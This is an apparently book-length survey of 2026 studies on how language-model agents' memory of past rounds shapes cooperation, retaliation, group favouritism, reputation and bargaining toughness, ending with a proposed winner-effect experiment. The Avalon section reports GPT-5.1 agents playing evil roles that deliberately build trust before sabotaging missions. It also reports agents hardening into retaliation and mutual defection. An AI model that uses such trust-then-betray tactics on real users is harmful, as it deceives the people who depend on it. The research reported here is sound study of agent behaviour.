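The programming contracts and slot machines in the last section could not react to an agent's behavior. When two agents meet repeatedly, each one's record includes the other's behavior as well as the outcomes. An agent may then become tougher because its partner cheated it, rather than because it became more confident.

### Seven models and four games

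Economists usually study cooperation in repeated games with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), each player got 200 points if both cooperated and 100 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 300 and the cooperator got nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player 100 more points in any single round, whatever the other player does.

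Repetition changes the sums. After each round there was a 99% chance of another, up to a limit of 500, and the agents knew the percentage. Suppose one defection would make the partner defect for ever. It gains 100 points now and loses 100 in every later round. If the chance of another round is d, the expected number of later rounds (ignoring the limit) is

d / (1 − d)

This is below 1 only if d is below one-half, so defecting benefits a player only then. When d is 0.99, a player who defected would give up 9,900 points to gain 100.

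The other three games contain a similar temptation. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim 2 to 5 points. If the claims are equal, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise both get the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher one loses 2. In the trust game, players get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator can get 20.

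Liu and colleagues had copies of one model play each other, reasoning in writing before each choice. They varied the number of past rounds an agent could see (the history length) from 0 to 80 and ran each combination three times. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices with 2 visible rounds and with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
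| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

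Some memory helped, since most models rarely cooperated in the public goods and trust games with no history at all. Past the first few rounds, more history often reduced cooperation, and Liu and colleagues count a decline in 18 of the 28 combinations. That count slightly overstates the harm because it includes Mistral-7B's three-point drop in the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only two of the seven models declined. GPT-OSS-20B fell furthest, from 92.1% to 20.6%.

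That fall lowered the scores of both of its copies, from about 189 points each per round with a short history to 114 with a long one. A winner effect would help one agent and hurt the other, but these agents ended up stuck in mutual defection.

Liu and colleagues suspect that stray defections start the trouble. Models choose with some randomness, and a long window keeps each slip visible for more rounds. If one move in a hundred is a stray defection, a window of two rounds, which contains four moves, includes at least one slip about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴). A window of 80 rounds contains 160 moves and includes at least one about 80% of the time. Any retaliation also stays in the record for both players to read.

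### What the agents wrote before choosing

To find out what was going wrong, the researchers counted words in about 378,000 pieces of the models' written reasoning. In one count, they compared forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "mutual benefit", with terms about risk and the past, such as "exploit", "retaliate" and "pattern". With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of these terms in the ten combinations where cooperation held up and 34% in the other 18.

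In a second count, words about betrayal and danger became no more common as histories grew, but words about trust and cooperation became rarer, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. The change in the agents' reasoning therefore seems to be more a loss of cooperative thinking than a rise in suspicion.

Word counts can't show that this loss caused the defections. Players who have defected for 80 rounds have little cooperation to write about, and a model looking at 80 rounds has more reason to use the word "pattern", whatever it then decides. Noticing defection also wasn't enough to provoke more of it, since some of the steadier models, including Llama-3.3-70B, mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning and still cooperated.

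### Unequal memories

The next test paired a copy that could see 2 rounds with a copy that could see 80. In the trust game, the copy with the long history cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Llama-4-Scout cooperated 4% of the time with the long history and 32% with the short one. Both copies played in the same games, so a generally hostile atmosphere can't explain the gap. Their roles might explain some of it, because the copy with the short history was always the first player and the payoffs in this game depend on the role.

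The public goods game, which has no such roles, put one short-memory agent with two long-memory agents. The short-memory agent cooperated more than the other two by 33 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Gemma-3-12B. The two Llama models showed practically no gap.

Liu and colleagues also describe distrust as contagious. This fits the results for GPT-OSS-20B, where giving one of three agents a long memory cut the group's cooperation from 47% to 28%. But Llama-4-Scout groups that mixed short and long memories cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups with all short or all long memories.

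### The same length with friendlier contents

To test whether the length of a prompt alone confuses a model, the researchers kept 80 rounds of the trust game in view but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The percentages below again show the share of choices that were cooperative.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real |
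|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | 10 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 3 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | 7 | 97 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45 | 2 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 35 | 45 |

The last two columns have the same history length, so length alone can't explain the collapse. This is the strongest of the five tests because the researchers changed little besides the contents of the record.

The last column is also higher than the first, so a long friendly record made the agents more cooperative than a short real one did. This suggests that a long history strengthens whatever pattern it contains. If that holds for bargaining, eighty notes about suppliers who gave in could push the cardboard agent further than two would. This is an extrapolation, because no agent in this experiment had a record of wins.

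The improvement faded as real rounds returned. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, Llama-4-Scout cooperated only 12% of the time. When the invented rounds in a variant of the traveller's dilemma included mutual defections as well as mutual cooperation, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3% of the time instead of 42%.

The experiment can't show why the contents matter. An agent might infer from 78 friendly rounds that its partner is trustworthy, or it might just continue the pattern in the text, like the models that copied replies they had never given. Both explanations predict the same choice, because both players cooperate in every friendly round.

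### Retraining on forward-looking reasoning

Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, selected regardless of which action followed. With 80 visible rounds, the retrained model cooperated more in every game.

| Game | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% | 14.7 points |
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 points |
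| Trust | 34.8% | 100.0% | 65.2 points |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 points |

Training can therefore remove most of the decline, even in games the model did not train on. It is less clear whether learning to look ahead caused the improvement. In the pool of forward-looking reasoning, 98% of examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It did learn more than to pick a particular label, because A0 was the cooperative option in the training game but is the least cooperative claim in the traveller's dilemma. Training a second copy on cooperative examples without forward-looking reasoning would help show which explanation is right.

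The published tests also pair the retrained model only with copies of itself, so they don't show whether it would keep cooperating with a partner that exploited it every round. If it would, this retraining would be a poor way to correct a bargaining agent that had become too tough.

### Without written reasoning

In the last test, the models gave their choice without writing any reasoning first. With 80 visible rounds in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. In the public goods game, Mistral-7B's rates were 100% and 50.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that deliberation generally makes the problem worse, partly because the models list past defections, which makes it easier to justify defecting themselves.

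These examples come from the game in which reasoning hurt each model most. Results in the other games are mixed. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 96.8% to 25.3% without written reasoning, almost as far as with it. GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 90.6% to 1.6% in the trust game. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed nothing to the public pool at almost every history length.

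Without reasoning, several models that looked immune made the same choice nearly all the time, whatever history they saw. Such insensitivity can produce constant defection as easily as constant cooperation. The test shows that reasoning does not always protect models, although it did stop planted errors from misleading Qwen3 models.

### Other models and shorter memories

All seven models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and most are small by current standards. A follow-up from the same group used even smaller ones, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared seven model families at three stages: after learning to predict text, after training on demonstrations, and after further tuning on preferences or rewards. Extending the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point at the first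 stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third. So much of the effect may come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. (Both players changed stage together, so they also produced different histories for each other to read.)

Much shorter histories can also make cooperation collapse. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a two-dimensional space and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperation was 90% when agents remembered nothing, 26% when they remembered one encounter with each opponent and 8% when they remembered three. The agents without memory could still see what each neighbour was currently doing, which may explain why they cooperated so much more than the memoryless agents in *The Memory Curse*. The collapse also depended on the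 personalities that the researchers had assigned to the agents, and cooperation largely survived without them.

Other results suggest that decline is not the rule. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), cooperation fell over a repeated dilemma in only three of twelve models, and contributions to a public good fell in only one. The strongest models have rarely been tested at this length. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 frontier models, but its repeated games last only 5 to 20 rounds.

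With small models, an average can also hide erratic play. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in ten-round games. Without messages between the players, agents switched moves between rounds 63.8% of the time, and with two of the models, most agents switched after every round. An agent that switches every round cooperates half the time without having become more or less cooperative towards anyone. Letting each player send one sentence before choosing cut the switching rate to 18.9%.

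### From known partners to strangers

The players in *The Memory Curse* never changed partners, so any decline in cooperation could have been specific to the opponent. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (October 2026) is more informative about general effects, because favouritism in that study grew with the number of past rounds and extended to strangers.

In this experiment, agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made one-off choices in which it could also keep points for itself. For 11 of 15 OpenAI models, having a history raised favouritism by roughly 3.5 to 8 points out of ten. For GPT-4.1-mini, the increase was 3.8 points towards familiar agents and 3.5 towards strangers known only by their group label.

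*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* replaced the agents' history with scripts to test its effect. Agents that read about groups favouring their own members also favoured their own group. This favouritism nearly vanished when everyone in the script had split evenly, and it reversed on all fifteen models when the agent's own group had favoured the other side. The agents were conforming to the behaviour they had seen, and they used the group label to decide which strangers it applied to.

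A winner effect depends on an agent's own results, so it matters whether an agent responds to its own history or to that of others. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during live play, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a script full of favouritism. The figure was 5.0 when the script showed only what other agents had done, and 0.2 when it showed only the agent's own past choices. Most of the older models also followed their own past choices, by about 4.5 points or more. This pattern hints that some newer models may give their own record less weight, but the evidence is weak because it concerns past choices rather than wins.

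Agents that were treated badly could also become less generous to those who weren't responsible. In another script, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. On 12 of the 15 models, the agent then gave less to the members who had not taken part, though they were not entirely innocent because they had tolerated the abuse. On 13 models, it kept eight or nine of its ten points. When one member merely cheated in a tournament, agents on 14 of the models gave the cheater nothing and treated the rest of the group much as before.

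The cardboard agent's rule that "suppliers give in" also generalizes about a whole group. When an individual's record conflicted with its group's, the individual's had more influence on the 11 stronger models, so a new supplier that held firm might soon correct the agent's rule.

Changing partners can also stop hostility from building up. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared fixed partners with shuffled ones. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at high rates either way, while Llama and Phi cooperated more when their partners changed, which suggests that their hostility was specific to particular partners. The difference may not be stable, since the paper recommends repeating each condition in independent runs.

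### Reputation in repeated games of Avalon

An agent's past can also change how others treat it. Avalon is a game of hidden roles. In a five-player game, three good players try to complete missions and two evil players try to sabotage them. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and everyone votes on it. Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games with agents based on GPT-5.1 in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, including 50 in a row with the same five agents. Roles were random in every game and became public at the end. Each agent then wrote notes on its own play and on the others, which it could read in later games.

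The agents developed reputations without being told to, and they referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. After 20 games, Ellawela ranked the players by how often the notes had described them in favourable terms such as "trustworthy" or "straightforward". Over the next 30 games, the top two players received 46% more places on approved teams than the bottom two (150 against 103). Excluding leaders' picks of themselves, the difference was 38%.

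This resembles a winner effect in one respect, because a good past led to a better position later. But the study measured how often others chose a player, not whether that player pressed its claims harder. For the human negotiators whose new counterparts knew about their earlier poor deals, a bad past led to a worse position.

The link between reputation and team places is also only a correlation, from a single set of five agents. All five ran on the same model, so lasting skill is an unlikely cause. Luck with roles is more likely. In the notes, the player named Bob was called "straightforward" 27 times after games it played as good and never after games it played as evil, so a player that drew good roles early on would have looked more trustworthy. Leaders may also have favoured certain names from the start. A count of team places for agents without memory would have tested this, but the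 study doesn't report one.

The agents could question a player's reputation. In game 35, one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had since turned evil. Evil players could also build trust deliberately within a game. With medium or high reasoning effort, they let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort.

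### Betrayal and defeat in the same record

In most of these games, an agent does badly in a round because its partner defected. A history that shows losses therefore also shows defections, and an agent that plays tougher afterward may be retaliating rather than reacting to the loss itself.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) examined each possible outcome of a round separately. They told each model what had happened in the previous round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, using neutral labels for the moves, and asked for its next choice 50 times. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated.

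| Model | It cooperated, partner defected | It defected, partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 49 | 28 |

In the first column, the agent is a clear loser, and three of the four models always retaliated. Copying their own last move can't explain this, because they would have cooperated again. The retaliation also doesn't fit a loser effect, which one would expect to produce submission.

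The second column shows what each model did after winning a round clearly, by defecting while its partner cooperated. Gemini defected again 49 times out of 50, compared with 29 times after both players had defected. Gemini had itself defected in both cases, so the better result seems to have encouraged it to keep defecting. This is the closest these experiments come to a winner effect, but the partner had just shown it could be exploited, and there is no evidence that the effect extends to other partners. Claude and Llama almost always returned to cooperation after exploiting their partner. GPT-5, the fifth model, did so 27 times out of 50.

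The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a poor place to look for a loser effect because it offers no safe way to back down. Compare Chicken. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 point and the swerver loses 1, a crash costs each driver 10, and nothing happens if both swerve. If q is the chance that the other driver goes straight, then

value of going straight = (1 − q) − 10q

value of swerving = −q

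Going straight is better only if q, the chance that the opponent also goes straight, is below 10%. A driver whose past defeats suggest that opponents never swerve should therefore swerve. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects the other to defect should defect too. So the same lesson from past defeats looks like submission in Chicken and aggression in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The falling cooperation in *The Memory Curse* is evidence that histories can make agents less willing to cooperate, but it isn't evidence for or against a loser effect.

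Retaliation may also end sooner than a loss of confidence would. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the experimenters forced one player to defect in the sixth round, and its partner retaliated. When they had the same player make a conciliatory move in the next round, the partner returned to cooperation. A single conciliatory move from an opponent should do much less to restore an agent's lost confidence.

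The wording of a record needs care, because an agent whose notes keep repeating that it won might become tougher in response to the word itself. Adding the sentence "Think about winning" to the prompt made three of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested defect almost all the time, although nobody had won anything.

Some researchers look for win-stay, lose-shift, the habit of repeating a move after a good result and changing it after a bad one. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained software to recognise this and three other standard strategies in records of play. The habit isn't a winner effect, because the repeated move may be cooperation. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) looks for it in rock-paper-scissors, where a defeat involves no betrayal, so changing moves after a loss can't be retaliation. But the game can't measure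 assertiveness either, because playing rock again is no bolder than switching to paper.

An experimenter could test for a loser effect with the game of Chicken, in which refusing to swerve is the assertive move. The agent would be given 2, 20 or 80 past rounds against programs that always swerve or never do, and would then play a new opponent with no known history, against whom it would have nothing to avenge. If agents with a record of defeats swerved more often than agents with no record, and more so after 80 rounds than after 2, that would be a loser effect that grows with history length.

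## What past deals and concessions do to an agent's next negotiation

Assertiveness is harder to measure in bargaining than in Chicken, where a driver either swerves or doesn't. A negotiator can open high and concede quickly, or open modestly and refuse to move, so the usual measures can give conflicting results for the same negotiation. Any test for winner and loser effects in bargaining therefore depends on what the experimenter counts as assertive.

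### Measuring how hard an agent bargains

Opening offers are easy to record, but dollar amounts don't compare well across products. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) therefore places every offer on a scale set by the two reservation values. For a seller, the formula is

(p − s) / (b − s)

where p is the offer, s is the lowest price the seller would take and b is the highest price the buyer would pay. For a buyer, the top line is b − p. The midpoint scores 0.5, and an offer above 1 asks for more than the other side could accept. In the house sale from *LLM Rationalis?*, with limits of $225,000 and $235,000, a seller who opens at $234,000 scores 0.9.

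An agent's opening offer depends heavily on what it knows. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, buyers that didn't know the seller's limit opened 0.41 higher on the scale than buyers in games where both sides knew both limits. For sellers the difference was 0.58. About two-thirds of the uninformed agents' openings were beyond what the other side could accept, compared with 5% to 7% under full information. A past deal often reveals something about the other side's limit, so it can change the next opening offer without changing the agent's confidence.

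Opening offers also affect the final price. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), copies of the same model bargained with each other 100 times. The correlation between the first offer and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, because the two sides' private limits varied from game to game and could have influenced both prices. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect by changing the opening offer. When the seller first asked $550 for a camera instead of $520, the average final price rose by $5 to $15, depending on the buyer's model. If a win makes an agent open higher, part of that increase will probably carry over to the final price.

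Concessions are harder to summarise. *LLM Rationalis?* fits an S-shaped curve to each party's offers:

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer at turn x, and tanh is a function that climbs from −1 to 1. The number d is the middle of the party's range of offers, 2b is the full distance it is prepared to move, a sets how abruptly it moves, and c sets when. Most of the movement happens within about 1.32/a turns (ignoring the sign of a). The paper's Concession-Rigidity Index compares this stretch with the total number of turns, T:

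index = 1 − 1.32 / (a × T)

Suppose two sellers of the house each make six offers, with d at $231,000 and b at $3,000. One moves gradually (a = 0.44) and the other suddenly (a = 2.2).

| Turn | Gradual seller | Sudden seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $233,400 | $234,000 |
| 2 | $232,700 | $234,000 |
| 3 | $231,600 | $233,400 |
| 4 | $230,400 | $228,600 |
| 5 | $229,300 | $228,000 |
| 6 | $228,600 | $228,000 |
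| Rigidity index | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the buyer accepts the last offer, the gradual seller gets 36% of the $10,000 between the two limits, and the sudden seller, which has the higher rigidity score, gets 30%. The index measures how briefly a party's concessions last, not how small they are, so GPT-4o-mini's high score as a seller doesn't show that it conceded little. The paper also describes rigidity as the share of turns in which a party repeats its offer or refuses to concede. By that definition, the gradual seller would score 0 and the sudden seller, which repeated its offer in two of its five moves, would score 0.4.

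It is safer to use simpler measures, such as the total dollars an agent gives up and whether it repeats its offer after a refusal. Even these measures need a rule for erratic behaviour. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later returned to $480, so comparing only its first and last offers would show no change.

Walking away is a sign of assertiveness only if a deal was possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, therefore score agents separately on negotiations with and without a price that both sides could accept. Where such a price exists, an agent's average share of the surplus (the gap between the two limits) is

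agreement rate × share of the surplus when it agrees

A win that makes an agent more assertive could slightly reduce what it earns on average. Suppose an agent takes 50% of the surplus when it reaches a deal and closes 90% of its negotiations, for an average of 45%. If a win led it to take 70% but close only 60%, its average would fall to 42%.

An agent's wording is a weaker guide to its results than its offers are. In the competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), dominant agents hedged less and claimed more value. But in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), where one agent asked another for something the other held, reframing the request clearly changed the asking agents' language, with little or no effect on the amounts they received.

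### When only trust passes between games

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* strictly controls what agents carry from one negotiation to the next. In its framework, TASMAN, the same five parties negotiate 20 different projects in a row. Each deal covers five issues and needs four of the five votes. One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. Some of the others are hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for more than their minimum.

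The agents lose the transcript when a game ends. They keep only a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other parties. Two of the three scoring methods update it like this:

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × rating for the latest game

Every score starts at 0.5, and each new rating moves it 30% of the way toward that rating. A party rated 0.2 in two successive games therefore falls to 0.41 and then to about 0.35. This is the rule for learning from surprises, with a learning rate of 0.3, applied to another party's reliability. The third method counts helpful and obstructive acts, gives older acts less weight, and takes the mean of a Beta distribution based on those counts.

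By the fifth game in the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of their assessments. Identifying the saboteur did not help much by itself. The table shows how often agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in the setting with one hard bargainer, with ranges across the three scoring methods.

| What the agents received | Games ending in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
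| Scores, with no advice on using them | 35.5% to 45.0% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Advice, with real scores | 58.0% to 68.5% |

The best result was 23 points above the baseline. Random scores with the same advice were 10 points above it, though that difference could be chance, so real information about the other parties may account for only 13 of the 23 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at most 16 points, and any gain it made in the setting with two hard bargainers could be chance.

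The advice worked by changing how agents used their scores. Agreement rose almost as much when advised agents received scores that unadvised agents had formed as when they formed their own. A bargaining agent might likewise have an accurate note about a past win and ignore it.

Trust affected assertiveness in TASMAN. With advice and freely chosen rating criteria, Grok's hard bargainer rejected 69.5% of the proposals that met its minimum, down from 76.4% without trust. Across all conditions, agents accepted acceptable offers from parties they trusted 9 to 40 percentage points more often than those from parties they distrusted. These effects are specific to each opponent. An agent carries forward four ratings of other parties' conduct that don't show whether it got nearly everything it wanted or barely beat its minimum.

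A win could still affect the next negotiation indirectly. When agents chose their own criteria, they gave about three-quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise. A party that gave in might therefore earn more trust, and its next proposal might be easier to accept. Winning would then make an agent more accommodating towards the opponent it had beaten, the reverse of an opponent-specific winner effect. The experiment didn't test this.

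Other memory designs could more easily produce an effect that extends beyond one partner. In Wu, Ma and colleagues' *EvolveMAS* (2026), an agent uses the result of each interaction to write both profiles of particular partners and general strategies for later use. In a six-party negotiation benchmark, an average of 5.40 parties agreed when groups used this design, compared with 4.90 when agents managed memory within their own context. This measures agreement rather than how hard agents pushed, so it is not evidence of a winner effect. But an experimenter could delete the partner profiles and keep the strategies, or the reverse, to test which of them carries the effect of a past win into the next negotiation.

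### The same suppliers all year

An agent that remembers its own prices has a good reason to bargain harder after a success. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents had ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run online shops, buying their stock from 576 suppliers. A fixed program made every supplier's pricing decisions, and a language model only put them into words.

Each supplier has a hidden floor for each item, and the floor doesn't change during the year. One of them quotes ¥149.81 for an item that shops normally resell at ¥199.75, and its floor is ¥101.27. Suppose the agent bargains it down to ¥115. The supplier never sells below its floor, so the floor can't be above ¥115. After several purchases at prices p₁ to pₙ, the agent knows that

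floor ≤ the lowest of p₁, …, pₙ

A buying agent that has bought from a supplier at ¥115 should open its next negotiation with that supplier at ¥115 or below, because opening at ¥118 would offer ¥3 more than it has shown it needs to pay. This is justified learning about the supplier's costs, though in a log it would look like a winner effect because a tougher opening follows a good deal. The inference would be just as sound if a different agent had won the ¥115 price. That price is much weaker evidence about other suppliers, which have their own minimum prices.

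The rule can mislead an agent that buys from a fraudulent supplier. About a quarter of the suppliers are dishonest, and some have floors of up to 1.5 times the honest level. An agent that bargains such a supplier down to its floor still overpays, so it would do better to compare the supplier with competitors.

Most models didn't keep the prices they had negotiated. Fan and colleagues measured how much each repeat order cost above the best earlier price for the same item from the same honest supplier. They divided the average by what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order. For example, an agent that pays ¥110, then ¥120, then ¥130 overpays by ¥10 and then ¥20, an average of ¥15. Across all six possible orders of these prices, counting a cheaper purchase as no overpayment, the average is ¥8.33, so the ratio is 1.8. If the prices had fallen each time, the ratio would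 have been 0.

Over 8,647 repeat orders, only two of the 18 models scored below 1, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.83) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.92), and the median was 1.37. Most agents' prices rose gradually over the year, so earlier good deals did not lead to better later ones.

Many of the agents may no longer have had the record of their earlier deals, so this isn't evidence against a winner effect. The system deletes the oldest text when the context window fills up and doesn't show closed deals again. Agents could save up to 20 notes, but only 2.1% of their actions involved the memory store. Fan and colleagues can't tell whether lost text, unused notes or poor reasoning caused the trend. Qwen's improvement is what we would expect from an agent that learns the lowest prices its suppliers will accept. A better test using the same logs would be whether agents make lower opening offers to new suppliers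 after a run of good deals with others.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one buying and one selling, negotiate 20 times with their past negotiations in the context window. They tried all 49 pairings of seven instructions, such as to be cunning, desperate or fair. In most pairings, an agent's average reward in the last five negotiations was close to its average in the first five.

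If early winners had pressed harder and early losers had yielded, the two sides' rewards should have drifted apart. They mostly didn't, which counts against a strong opponent-specific winner effect in this model. Such an effect is still possible, because a buyer that grew bolder after good deals could have met a seller that grew more stubborn after bad ones. Early success also depended largely on the instructions rather than chance, and no agent ever met a new opponent.

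### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly given language-model negotiators a win or a loss and then tested them against a new counterpart. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, and the cardboard agent can serve as the example.

1. **A first negotiation with a scripted supplier.** The agent may pay up to $100 a pallet. The supplier starts at $120 and comes down to $98 on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent does.
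2. **An ending chosen at random.** In the win group, the supplier suddenly accepts the agent's latest offer. In the loss group, it declares $98 final. In the neutral group, an equally long message explains that another department has taken over the purchase, and the agent never learns the result.
3. **An explanation for half of each group.** These agents also read that a coin toss, not anything either side did, decided how the talks ended. The others read a sentence of the same length about delivery.
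4. **A second negotiation over a different product.** The agent now buys printer paper, from either the same supplier or a new one. Both follow the same script, which rejects the first offer and replies with a price the agent could afford. The agent holds firm if it repeats its offer or lowers it.

All three groups go through the same negotiation until the ending. The agents' own earlier messages are equally tough on average, so copying them can't make one group firmer than another. The neutral history is as long as the others, so length can't explain a difference. Changing the product makes what the agent learned about cardboard prices less useful.

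Some agents in the loss group will refuse to pay $98 and walk away, but the analysis should still count them in that group. Dropping them would remove the most stubborn agents from only one group and make the loss group look more submissive than it is.

Scripted counterparts also keep variation on the other side from hiding the effect. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* paired every asking agent with every holding agent, so the analysis could separate their influence. When the agents most likely to exaggerate the difference were excluded, the holder's identity explained 22% of the variation in how much changed hands, and the asker's only 4%. If the second supplier were a live model, a modest change in the buyer could easily go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues' simulator offers a template, because its counterparts have hidden limits and a fixed bargaining policy. The second supplier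 must also have no information about the first result.

The comparison between the win group and the neutral group would then separate several explanations.

| What a win does to the agent | New supplier | Same supplier | New supplier, agent told of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, beyond copying its earlier style | No change | No change | No change |
| Teaches it about that supplier | No change | Firmer | No change |
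| Teaches it about its own strength, or suppliers in general | Firmer | Firmer | No change |
| Gives it a bare tendency to press | Firmer | Firmer | Firmer |

The last two rows would both be general winner effects. They differ in whether the agent has a good reason for its behaviour.

Agents that lost should be compared separately with the neutral group. A loser effect would make them concede more readily to a new supplier. If they behaved like the people who had lost money to their negotiating partner, they would demand more from the supplier that beat them and treat a new supplier as usual. Loss-chasing could make them tougher with both suppliers.

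### How many negotiations it would take

Suppose agents with a neutral history hold firm in 50% of negotiations, and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 60% after a win. The usual standards allow a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and demand an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of negotiations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

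where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that match those standards. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

The design combines three histories, two kinds of supplier and two explanations, which makes 12 groups and 4,620 second negotiations, an average of 385 per group. The rivulus experiment had 60 contests in each treatment. Researchers could halve the number of first negotiations by copying each agent's record and using it with both kinds of supplier.

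Smaller effects take far more negotiations to detect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would take only about 90 negotiations per group, while a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560. Showing that the coin explanation removes a 10-point effect would take roughly 780 per group, more than detecting the effect itself, because it compares two differences, each with its own error.

The formula treats every negotiation as independent, but hundreds of runs with one product and one set of instructions would mainly show how the model handles that case. The runs should therefore cover many products and many wordings of the instructions, and every group should include each version.

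A pilot study should also check that agents have room to change. Most of the models in *LLM Rationalis?* ignored explicit information about bargaining strength, such as which side had a better alternative or was short of time. A record of one win might have no more influence on such models. A winner effect also could not be detected if nearly all agents in the neutral group already held firm, so the experimenter should adjust the supplier's script until about half of them hold firm.

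Finding no difference between the groups is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect above a chosen size. It found that changing the framing shifted the amounts by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, if at all. The negotiation experiment could use the same test to rule out, for example, any winner effect above five percentage points.

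### Whether models recognise the experiment

If the experiment found that agents bargain harder after a win, a sceptic could argue that the language models were only reproducing the winner effects described in their training data.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection against a different experiment. In that experiment, pairs of models earned points for choosing the same word, and whole populations settled on shared conventions. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked each one ten times whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most could identify a coordination game, most answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that the group would settle on one option. The conventions might therefore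 have come from the models' knowledge of earlier research and not from their interaction.

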